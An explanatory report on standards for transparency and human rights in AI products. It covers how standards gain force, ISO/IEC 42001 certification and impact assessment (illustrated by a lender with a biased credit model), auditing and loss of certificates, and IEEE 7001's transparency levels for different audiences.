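# Standards for transparency and human rights in AI products: what they require, who follows them and who enforces them

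## What a standard is and how it comes to bind a company

A growing number of standards cover what companies that sell or use machine learning products should disclose about how a system works, and how they should assess the ways it may affect people's rights. A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, so that many people can do it the same way repeatedly. Wi-Fi and the JPEG image format are familiar examples. The examples in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), include newer standards on bias in algorithms and on privacy in consumer products.

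Following a standard is normally voluntary. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which governs how European standards are made, defines a standard as a specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". In practice, a customer or a statute may leave a company little choice but to comply.

Standards also differ in what they cover. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as how accurate it must be or what its manual must contain. A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves a new model, who records complaints and how often senior staff review the results. An organisation can fully meet a management system standard and still sell a poor product, because the standard sets no requirements for the product. Other documents, such as ISO 26000 on social responsibility, contain only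 recommendations, so a company cannot pass or fail them.

### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards. Each has one member per country, a national body that may be public or private. The two write AI standards together in a shared subcommittee. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts and also work through national bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the subject. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose working groups people and companies can join directly.

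All of these bodies draft by consensus, which means they work through serious objections but don't need everyone to agree. At ISO, a proposal for a new standard needs the approval of a simple majority of the countries taking part in the relevant committee, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The experts write a draft in a working group, where they act as independent specialists rather than national delegates. The committee's members then comment and vote, sometimes over several drafts. Every national body in ISO then has three months to vote on the text, and later two months for a final yes-or-no vote.

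In both of those last votes, the draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The limit on negative votes can be harder to meet. If thirty participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft's 70 per cent support is enough to meet the first condition. But 30 per cent of the votes are negative, so the draft fails unless at least six countries from outside the committee also vote yes.

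IEEE seeks at least 75 per cent approval from a ballot pool that can include people who took no part in the drafting (IEEE, 2023). Even above that rate, the drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with comments. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm, also requires committees to watch for signs that one company or interest group dominates the work.

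Such rules protect the people who draft the standards, who come mostly from industry. OHCHR found that participants in many standards processes have overwhelmingly corporate backgrounds. Large companies from a handful of high- and middle-income countries lead, since few others can pay for years of meetings. Human rights specialists are scarce, and outsiders often cannot read the working papers. The office drew on an expert consultation and written submissions, and its attendance figures come from internet and telecommunications bodies, not AI committees. These findings are therefore good evidence of a general pattern but weaker evidence about any one AI standard. The pattern still matters because the drafters decide how much disclosure is enough.

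European standards are also slow to draft, taking six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut this to four years and repeal the 2012 standardisation regulation (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, argued in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for whether a harmonised standard respects fundamental rights.

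### Laws, codes of practice and principles

A legislature adopts a law, the law applies to people who never agreed to it, and a court or an authority can penalise a breach. A standard has none of these features on its own. A code of practice is closer to a standard. In the EU's AI rules, it is a voluntary text that helps companies meet a legal obligation. It is usually written faster than a standard, and outside the standards bodies. A statement of principles is less specific. Its drafters name values such as fairness or transparency and leave readers to work out how to apply them.

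An outsider can check compliance with a standard or a code more easily than with a principle. "Hiring software should be transparent" is a principle, and two honest people could disagree about whether a product satisfies it. "The supplier shall give each customer a list of the data fields that the software scores" could be a line in a standard or a code, and an auditor can ask to see the list. An authority needs a law to fine a supplier who withholds the list.

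### How a standard gains force

Some companies adopt a standard simply because their managers find it useful. At a meeting between OHCHR and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, participants mentioned clarity about expected conduct and help with emerging regulation as benefits. A company that adopts a standard for this reason can usually drop it without penalty, though falsely claiming in public to follow one may break consumer law.

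Certification adds an outside check. Suppose a firm sells software that screens CVs and wants to show its customers that it manages AI responsibly. It hires a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The auditors read the firm's procedures, interview staff and look for records showing that people follow the procedures. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate. IEC classes this as third-party assessment because the certifier is neither the firm nor its customer.

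Because the firm pays the certifier, customers may wonder how careful the audit was. To address this concern, an accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether the certifier is competent. In July 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for certifiers of AI management systems that accreditation bodies can use in these assessments (ISO, 2025). A firm that fails its audit gets no certificate, and one that lets its procedures lapse can lose the certificate it has, but neither pays a fine. The certificate does not show that the software treats women and men alike, because the auditors examined the firm's management and not the software's results.

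A standard binds a supplier more strongly when a buyer writes it into a purchase contract. The supplier then owes compliance just as it owes delivery, and the buyer can withhold payment or terminate if the supplier falls short, depending on the terms. Public buyers in the EU have long defined their technical requirements by reference to European or international standards, or an equivalent, under rules summarised in the EU's 2012 regulation. Public procurement comes to around 15 per cent of EU GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. However, normally only the buyer and supplier can enforce the contract, which leaves out people affected by the product, such as rejected job applicants.

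Lawmakers can also cite a standard. OHCHR notes that states sometimes make compliance mandatory, especially for safety, and sometimes accept it as evidence of lawful behaviour. The EU takes the second approach with harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the company has to prove the breach. A company can comply in other ways, but it then has to show that it meets the law's requirements.

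Finally, lawmakers can require a disclosure or an assessment directly, without relying on a standard, as New York City did when it required bias audits of certain hiring tools. As a result, a company may have to follow a practice that is optional for a competitor elsewhere.

### Who needs to know what

Disclosed information that helps one reader may be useless to another. For example, different readers need very different information about the CV-screening tool.

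| Audience | What they would need to know |
|---|---|
| Users: recruiters at the hiring company | What a score means, which jobs the supplier tested the tool on, how often it errs, when to overrule it |
| People subject to the decision: job applicants | That software scored them, what information it used, the main reason for a rejection, how to ask for a human review |
| Auditors | Test data and methods, pass rates by sex, age and ethnic group, a record of changes between versions, access to run tests of their own |
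| Regulators | Who is responsible, the full technical documentation, logs of complaints and malfunctions, what the company did about them |
| The public | Which employers use the tool and for what, with a readable summary of the audit results |

Applicants and auditors need different information. Source code is of little use to an applicant, as is a one-line notice that "this employer uses AI" to an auditor. Publishing more can also do harm. The test data may contain real people's CVs, which the supplier cannot publish without invading their privacy, and a full account of the scoring would help some applicants to game it. One reason to have auditors and regulators is that they can see such material in confidence.

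Calling an AI product "transparent" means little without saying to whom it is transparent. A supplier may give recruiters an excellent manual while applicants never learn that software read their CVs. The word "user" can hide this gap. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Applicants have the most to lose, but they fall into neither category.

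### Rights, severity and risk to people

Hiring software can affect the right to work and the right not to suffer discrimination. Any system that learns from biased past decisions can also discriminate. Almost any product that collects personal data or infers personal facts from it raises privacy concerns. Systems that rank or remove posts affect freedom of expression, and so can surveillance, because people who expect to be watched may censor themselves. Systems used in policing and the courts can affect liberty and the right to a fair trial.

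The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the main international reference on companies' human rights responsibilities. The Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental rights body, endorsed the 31 principles on 16 June 2011. They apply to all states and companies but create no new obligations in international law. Their three parts cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy.

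Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states must protect people against abuse by businesses through legislation, enforcement and the courts. The principles also advise governments to combine voluntary and mandatory measures and to promote respect for rights through the contracts they sign as buyers.

Companies should avoid infringing rights and should address harms they are involved in, even where national law demands less. To do this, they need a published policy committing them to respect rights, a way to remedy harm, and human rights due diligence. Due diligence is a continuing process in which a company assesses its actual and potential effects on rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action works, and communicates what it has done. The assessment should include meaningful consultation with people the product may affect.

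How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. An employer that rejects job applicants because of a biased score would plausibly be causing the harm, and the software's supplier would plausibly be contributing to it. Each should stop its part and help to remedy the damage. A company that only hosts the software may be directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, without causing or contributing to it. It should use any influence it has over the others but need not provide the remedy itself.

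A remedy can be an apology, compensation, or a court order that stops the practice. States must take appropriate steps to make remedies available, and companies should run or join complaint channels. The United Nations text lists obstacles such as the cost of a claim, the difficulty of finding a lawyer and unequal access to information. Lack of information is the first obstacle for applicants rejected by the CV tool. If they don't know that software rejected them, they have no reason to complain, so they must be told before they can get any remedy.

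Under the Guiding Principles, a company with several problems should first address the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope) and how far the victims can be restored to their situation before the harm ("irremediable character").

Suppose the CV tool misreads a date format and drops 2,000 applications for summer jobs, but the employer notices within two days and reruns the batch. Suppose it also marks down long gaps in employment, which keeps 50 people with chronic illnesses out of their profession for years. The date error has the wider scope, but the penalty for gaps is graver and much harder to undo, so there is a stronger case for addressing it first. This is a judgement, and another assessor could weigh the numbers differently, because there is no formula for trading scope against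 scale. Severity is also relative to the other harms the same company has found, so "severe" ratings from different companies are not comparable.

All of this concerns risk to people, whereas ordinary corporate risk management deals with risk to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad press. A serious risk to people can pose little risk to the company. If the 50 applicants never discover why they failed, the supplier's expected legal cost is close to zero and its risk register may list nothing. An insurance policy, or a clause that shifts liability to the employer, would lower the supplier's risk further without helping the applicants. The United Nations text therefore allows companies to make human rights due diligence part of their general risk management only if it covers risks to the people whose rights are at stake, not just material risks to the company.

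### Four questions for any standard

Voluntary standards, EU codes and city ordinances differ so much in form that a comparison needs fixed points. Four questions supply them.

1. Who must act? It may be the developer, the organisation that uses the system, or both. A duty on the developer alone can miss harm that arises from how an employer uses the tool.
2. What must they disclose or assess? For a disclosure, the answer should include the audience. For an assessment, it should include whether the risk is to people or to the company.
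3. Who checks? The company may check itself, pay an auditor, or face a regulator with powers to inspect. Sometimes nobody checks.
4. What follows a failure? The company may lose a certificate or a contract, pay a fine, or have to compensate someone. It may also face no consequence at all.

Evidence that companies follow a standard is easy to mistake for evidence that someone enforces it. Certificates, filings and published disclosures are signs of adoption, meaning that companies use a standard. Enforcement requires an authority that checks and can impose consequences. A rule can be widely adopted with hardly any enforcement, or the reverse.

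## ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005: certified management of AI and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services. Both a bank that buys a scoring model and the model's developer can therefore seek a certificate. In 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the certifiers.

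### What a company has to set up

A lender might want a certificate for the way it manages the machine learning models behind its consumer loans. It would first set the scope of its management system, meaning the activities and AI systems that the rules will cover. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), a draft European edition that reproduces the international text, requires the company to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties when setting the scope. Within those limits, the company chooses the scope itself, so the lender could include its loan models and leave out the chatbot that contacts borrowers about late payments.

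The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist in which India's accreditation body quotes the rules for certifiers clause by clause. This should stop the lender from getting only part of an AI system certified, but probably wouldn't prevent it from leaving an entire system out of the scope.

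Next, senior management adopts an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. It must also provide a framework for setting objectives, which are results the organisation sets for itself, such as a maximum error rate. The organisation has to make the policy available to outsiders only "as appropriate".

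The lender then decides what level of risk it will accept. It identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, estimates how likely each is, and works out the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. Harm to borrowers therefore counts, but the lender looks for it by starting from its own objectives. If those are all commercial, the lender may overlook harm that costs it no money.

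A separate AI system impact assessment focuses on the people affected instead. CEN's text defines it as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The lender must carry it out at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, and must consider the results in its risk assessment. For a loan model, the lender might record that a wrong refusal can make someone lose a home or turn to a more expensive lender.

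After both assessments, the lender chooses its controls, which are measures that keep a risk at its current level or change it. It must compare its choices with Annex A of the standard, which lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. The lender then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

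A company can exclude an Annex A control if its own risk assessment finds no need for it, so a weak risk assessment can reduce what the company has to do. Impact assessment is harder to avoid than most controls, including those on information for outsiders, because the standard's main clauses also require it and a company cannot opt out of those.

Finally, the lender has to complete an internal audit and act on its findings before it is ready for the certifier. The internal auditors, who may be staff or hired outsiders, check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules. Senior managers review the results, and the company has to correct any failure to meet a requirement, which auditors call a nonconformity.

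### The controls on impact assessment and on information

The controls that most directly concern rights and transparency are in group A.5, on impact assessment, and group A.8, on information for users and other interested parties. Cyberday's compliance guide *A.5.4* explains that organizations must assess a system's impacts on individuals and groups from its conception to its retirement. Aviso Consultancy's *Assessing Societal Impacts of AI Systems* describes a parallel duty to assess effects on society, whether beneficial or harmful.

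| Control | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.2 Impact assessment process | Set up a process for assessing consequences for individuals, groups and societies | The method, who carries it out, what triggers an assessment |
| A.5.3 Documentation | Record the results and keep them for a defined period | The length of the period, whether outsiders can read the results |
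| A.5.4 Individuals and groups | Assess and document potential impacts on them | Which groups to compare, how to measure harm, how much is too much |
| A.5.5 Societal impacts | Assess and document potential impacts on society | Which effects to include, how to weigh benefits against harms |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Determine what information users need and provide it | How much detail is necessary |
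| A.8.3 External reporting | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | The form of the channel, how quickly to reply, whether to offer a remedy |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Plan how to tell users about incidents | Which events count as incidents, how soon to tell users |
| A.8.5 Information for interested parties | Determine and document its obligations to report information to them | Whether to disclose anything beyond those obligations |

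The impact controls contain no numerical thresholds. The lender has to assess effects on groups, but the controls don't name the groups or set a maximum difference between their approval rates, so two lenders with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about them and both conform. The lender also doesn't have to consult affected people, although meaningful consultation is part of human rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles.

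The information controls provide more for users than for the people a system affects. If the lender buys its model from a supplier, the supplier's users are the lender's loan officers, who receive information under controls A.8.2 and A.8.4. A refused applicant is at most an interested party. CEN's text defines that term broadly enough to include anyone affected by a decision, but the company decides which parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address.

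Control A.8.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a lender to identify what it is already obliged to tell loan applicants, for example under consumer credit law. It does not require the lender to tell applicants that software scored them if the law does not. A.8.3 requires a reporting channel that is open to outsiders, but the channel helps only applicants who know that a model was used to refuse them.

### Guidance on doing an impact assessment

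A company that wants more direction can turn to ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page document published in May 2025 (ISO, 2025). It is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it, and a certifier cannot refuse a certificate for departing from it. It covers how to run an assessment and what to record, and includes a sample template.

A thorough record for the lender's model would describe the training data and its quality, the algorithm, the intended and unintended uses, and the places and languages in which the model operates. It would also list the people directly affected, the benefits and harms to them, the effects of failure or foreseeable misuse, and the measures the lender has taken. It would contain far more than the one-page form that a careless reader might think satisfies control A.5.3.

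Under the final draft, dated 26 January (ISO, 2025), a company should consider a new assessment when, among other things, the data, the system's performance, its intended use or the applicable law changes, and should complete the assessment before making the change. If the lender retrained its model on data from a new country, it would reassess the effects on people there before using the new version.

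The draft also leaves large decisions to the company. A company can reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems, as long as it documents what it means by the term. This saves effort on trivial systems, but a company that defines high risk narrowly will do few full assessments. The draft also lists the company's risk appetite and competitive landscape among the factors that can shape the process. Companies normally consider these factors when managing their own risk, but they could draw an assessment's focus away from risk to people.

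The two standards define impact assessment differently. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify, evaluate and address impacts, whereas the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 describes a process in which the organisation considers them. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 remains bound by its stronger wording.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, defines a taxonomy of information elements, which are facts that a company might disclose about an AI system, and relates them to the needs of different audiences. The elements range from the setting in which a system operates to its models and datasets. The standard does not require anyone to disclose them, but a buyer could use the taxonomy to specify in a contract which facts a supplier must provide.

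### Where human rights appear

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and the controls in Annex A refer to individuals, groups and societies. Human rights appear instead in the implementation guidance in Annex B. According to *Assessing Impacts of AI Systems*, a guide from the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, the factors in that guidance include a person's legal position, life opportunities and well-being, as well as "universal human rights". The standard requires companies to consider this guidance when they implement controls, but not to reach a finding on any particular right.

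ISO/IEC 42005 is likewise limited in scope to "individuals and societies". ISO's final draft lists human rights impact assessment among its abbreviations, beside privacy, environmental and financial assessments, and has an annex on aligning an AI impact assessment with other kinds. This suggests that the drafters saw a human rights assessment as a separate but related exercise that a company might coordinate with its AI assessment.

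This difference in wording affects how companies assess harm. If an applicant is refused because of their ethnic origin, a company could record the refusal as a moderate impact on an individual because the sum of money is small. Under discrimination law, the same refusal would be a possible violation, whatever the sum. An assessor working from a list of rights has to ask about discrimination, but one working from a general list of impacts might not. A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to do a full human rights assessment, since the standard allows companies to go beyond the minimum.

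### Who the auditors are and what they look at

Before ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers followed ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. It requires every auditor to have at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team must together understand bias, data quality, impact assessment and the legal obligations that apply to AI. The standard does not list human rights among the required knowledge.

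There is also a shortage of people with the experience to lead audits. A team leader should have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but three audits of information security management are accepted instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. Some early certificates therefore rest on the judgement of team leaders whose audit experience is in information security.

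To keep auditors independent, ISO bars certifiers from advising clients on AI management, carrying out clients' internal audits or recommending specific solutions. For example, a certifier can tell a lender that its bias procedure is inadequate but cannot sell it a better one.

An initial audit has two stages. The auditors first study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready, then look for evidence that people follow the procedures and that the procedures work. NABCB's checklist requires the auditors to explain at the closing meeting that they have seen only a sample and that some uncertainty therefore remains. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

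A company can negotiate the certifier's access to its model. Before the audit, it can tell the certifier that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit does not take place until the two sides agree on access. This rule prevents a company from hiding everything, but it allows an audit in which nobody outside the company examines the data.

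### A certified lender with an unfair model

Suppose the lender's model gives lower scores to people who have lived in the country for less than five years. Among applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, it approves 70 per cent of long-term residents but 50 per cent of recent immigrants. If 1,000 such immigrants apply each year, the lender refuses 200 more of them than it would at the rate for long-term residents. The model is within the certified scope, but whether the auditor notices the problem depends mainly on what the lender has written down.

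| What the lender did | Likely result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Its procedures require a yearly comparison of approval rates by group, but staff skipped it | A nonconformity, if the auditors' sample includes this model |
| It set a maximum gap of 5 percentage points, measured a gap of 20 and took no action | A nonconformity, because the lender missed its own objective and did not correct the failure |
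| It measured the gap, and managers accepted it as a remaining risk | Probably a pass, if the gap falls within the lender's own risk criteria |
| It never compared immigrants with other applicants | Probably a pass, unless the auditors judge the impact assessment too thin |

Auditors are good at finding failures like the first two because they compare what a company promised with what it did. The rules direct them to check whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. For example, if a lender commits to a maximum gap between groups, the auditor can test whether it stayed within that limit.

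The auditors have a harder problem if managers accept the gap as a remaining risk, since doing so may break the law. They have to judge whether the management system enables the lender to meet its legal requirements, so they should ask how the lender keeps track of discrimination law. But according to the checklist, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". An auditor may well challenge managers who have accepted a gap this wide, but has no power to rule that they have discriminated.

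The lender that never compared the groups may be the most common case. A skilled auditor could ask why the impact assessment does not mention recent immigrants, and could record a nonconformity if the lender has no good answer. However, the rules do not require the auditor to run the model on test applications or calculate approval rates. If the lender has a signed assessment that rates the risk to fairness as low, and staff followed the procedure for writing it, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

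The problem could also come to light if a refused applicant complains to the certifier, which must then consider whether the lender's management system is working and refer a valid complaint to the lender. The certifier can also audit the lender at short notice. But the applicant would need to suspect the model and know who certified the lender, and would still lack figures for other applicants. A journalist or campaign group with data on many refusals would have a better chance of exposing the problem.

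### How a company loses its certificate

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier checks parts of the system in a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, and the whole system in a recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the lender has not corrected a major nonconformity by the expiry date, the certifier cannot extend the certificate.

The certifier must suspend a certificate earlier if, for example, the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, or the client refuses to allow audits at the required frequency. A client can also request suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. According to NABCB's checklist, a suspension lasts no more than six months in most cases. The certifier restores the certificate if the client resolves the problem. Otherwise, it must withdraw the certificate or reduce its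 scope to exclude the parts that fail to meet the requirements.

After withdrawal, the company must stop using advertising that refers to its certification. It can appeal, and people who were not involved in the audit or the decision must handle the appeal. A buyer can check whether a certificate is still valid by asking the certifier or searching CertSearch, an online database run by the International Accreditation Forum. Buyers can also get alerts there when a certificate they are watching changes status.

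If the lender loses its certificate, it could lose business partners who insist on one. Suspension does not itself reopen the 200 refused applications or entitle the applicants to compensation. ISO requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover for damage, but describes this as cover for breaches of organisational obligations and states that it is not product liability.

### How many companies have certificates

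Nobody has published a reliable worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey of certificates covers 16 standards in its 2024 edition, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. One vendor in this market estimated the total at below 500 in early 2026. The ISO survey recorded 96,709 certificates for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025). That standard is nearly two decades older, so the gap reflects how new the market for AI certification is more than how popular the AI standard will become.

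The number of accredited certifiers is easier to track because they announce their accreditations. Japan's accreditation body for these systems opened its scheme the day after ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025 and accredited its first two certifiers on 14 January 2026 (ISMS-AC, 2026). BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first certifier to gain both British and Dutch accreditation. The American accreditation body ANAB approved the German certifier DQS on 26 February 2026 and BSI on 10 March. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* announces an accreditation by the Italian body Accredia in July 2026. These announcements give only a minimum count, but they show large certification firms entering the market in several countries within a year.

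Many of the best-known AI companies already hold certificates. In a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. She notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations, so a reader has to check each certificate's scope. The certification AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, the workplace assistant Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. It did not cover Amazon's image recognition service, which can compare faces.

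A certificate's scope can also differ from what a customer might assume. The certificate issued to the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. A customer who saw only the words "ISO 42001 certified" could think it covers AI features in the company's products. The certificate states that it does not authorise the labelling of products. ISO/IEC 42006 requires this statement on every certificate, along with the version of the statement of applicability on which the certificate is based.

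Anyone can learn which version of the statement of applicability applied, but the company doesn't have to publish the statement. Without it, an outsider can't tell which controls the company excluded.

Company announcements are also poor evidence that certification improves products. In November 2025 AWS reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. This is a good sign that AWS was following its own management system, but it gives no information about error rates or bias in the four services. A study of outcomes would need data such as approval rates from comparable certified and uncertified lenders, before and after certification. Certifiers must keep such data about their clients confidential unless the client makes it public or the law requires disclosure.

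### The argument over certifying a process

Bologa describes ISO/IEC 42001 as AI's first global trust mark, but accepts that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that Gemini is free from bias, and notes continuing scepticism about private certification. The main reason for concern is that the lender writes its own objectives and risk criteria, pays the auditor, and passes if its conduct matches its documents. A lender that promises little about fairness is therefore easier to certify than one that promises a lot and falls slightly short.

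Publicity can make a certificate seem to prove more than it does. Integral Ad Science, an advertising measurement company, extended its certificate to further products in 2026. Its press release, *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System*, presented the certification as showing that its use of AI was safe, responsible and transparent. A management system audit is weak evidence that the products themselves are safe. Certifiers have to act against misleading references to a certificate, but they depend on income from the clients they would be correcting.

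Defenders of the standard can reply that process is the only thing a single standard can audit across industries. A hospital's triage software, a lender's credit model and an advertising tool have no common measure of harm. Even for credit, experts disagree about whether a fair model should have equal approval rates, equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for every group, and in general a model cannot satisfy all of these at once. A fixed test would also soon be out of date. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told Bologa that it is hard for rigid rules to keep up with the technology, and that standards had given his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. Synthesia has an interest in lighter rules, but his point about speed is reasonable.

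This is a good argument against setting one worldwide limit on the gap between groups, but a weaker one against requiring every company to measure that gap. The standard could require a lender to choose a measure of fairness, explain the choice, apply the measure to named groups and publish the result, without setting what the result must be. Auditors could check all of this with their existing methods. The drafters left these decisions to the company, presumably so that organisations of every size could use the standard, but this flexibility disadvantages people in the position of the refused applicants.

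Process certification can also be combined with product tests. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can build on a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work. The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI products themselves, and a separate European standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management that the Act requires of providers. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. She warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so the certificate would be most available to companies that have little trouble winning customers' trust without it.

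## IEEE 7001: measurable levels of transparency

Auditors who certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examine how it manages AI. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets requirements for the system, its documentation, and how its makers design and test it. It scores a system from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001* and believe it was the first attempt to write a standard on transparency.

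### From principles to levels

IEEE SA launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in 2016. More than 700 experts worked on the initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* reports, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. One of the reports' eight general principles is that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. IEEE 7001 stems from a recommendation in the section on that principle, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a database entry that reproduces the standard's scope and purpose.

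Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, but complain that each body has its own vague definition. IEEE responded with the 7000 series, standards that turn ethical concerns into something engineers can work with. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists several drafts, including ones on the handling of personal data, systems that nudge people's behaviour and machines that fail safely. Work on 7001 began in December 2016, and the standard came out on 4 March 2022, according to IEEE (2022). It is free to read.

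IEEE 7001 covers robots, vehicles, and software such as chatbots, medical diagnosis tools and loan recommendation systems. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand.

### What each level requires

The five groups want information for different purposes. Users need to predict what a machine will do. Members of the public, including bystanders, need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. Certification agencies check whether the machine is safe, and incident investigators work out what went wrong. Lawyers and expert witnesses rely on the investigators' findings in court or insurance disputes.

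Winfield and colleagues give every level for users and investigators, in a version shortened for robots. They use examples to describe some levels for the other groups. A dash in the table marks a level they do not describe.

| Level | Users | Public and bystanders | Certification agencies | Incident investigators | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | The system identifies itself as a machine | A technical specification and evidence of testing | A device that records and replays the situation around an accident | Certified quality management |
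| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | Warnings and information about the data it collects | Descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs | An ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | – | A high-level model or simulation of the system | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions | Processes for ethical governance |
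| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | – | – | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions | Complete audit trails for all of the above |
| 5 | Not defined | – | – | Tools for visualising the log | – |

At higher levels, certification agencies may also need the source code and everything required to repeat the maker's tests. For systems that learn, they would need to know what is in the training data and where it came from.

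The drafters wanted a yes-or-no test at every level, in which an assessor checks whether the product has the required feature. They set level 1 at what a well-designed product already had or could easily add, and made the higher levels progressively harder. Some were still research problems in 2021, such as building a robot that could answer "why" and "what if" questions from non-experts. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has what levels 1 to 3 require. For users, a maker can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones, for example by offering a simulation without a manual.

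A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. This requirement is so weak that a lender could meet it by giving its loan officers a manual for their credit model while telling applicants, investigators and everyone else nothing. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and say that the maker should report the level for each group.

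Refused loan applicants are not users under IEEE 7001 either, and the standard has no separate group for them. If the lender treats them as members of the public, they should learn at level 1 that a machine is involved and at level 2 what data it collects, but the standard places the function that explains a decision in the levels for users.

### Specifying and assessing transparency

A company can apply IEEE 7001 before it builds anything, by writing a System Transparency Specification that sets a level for each group. Winfield and colleagues invent a firm called nextVac, which plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It decides that investigators will need level 3, a log that includes the robot's high-level decisions. It considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the robot will have few behaviours and won't learn. Writing down why a higher level is unnecessary is useful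 because someone can later challenge the reason. A hospital could copy the levels into its purchase contract and hold the supplier to them.

The standard doesn't set the level of transparency a given product needs. The drafters recommend deciding this through an ethical risk assessment, and the British guide BS 8611 offers a method for doing one. They expect that safety-critical systems will generally need higher levels.

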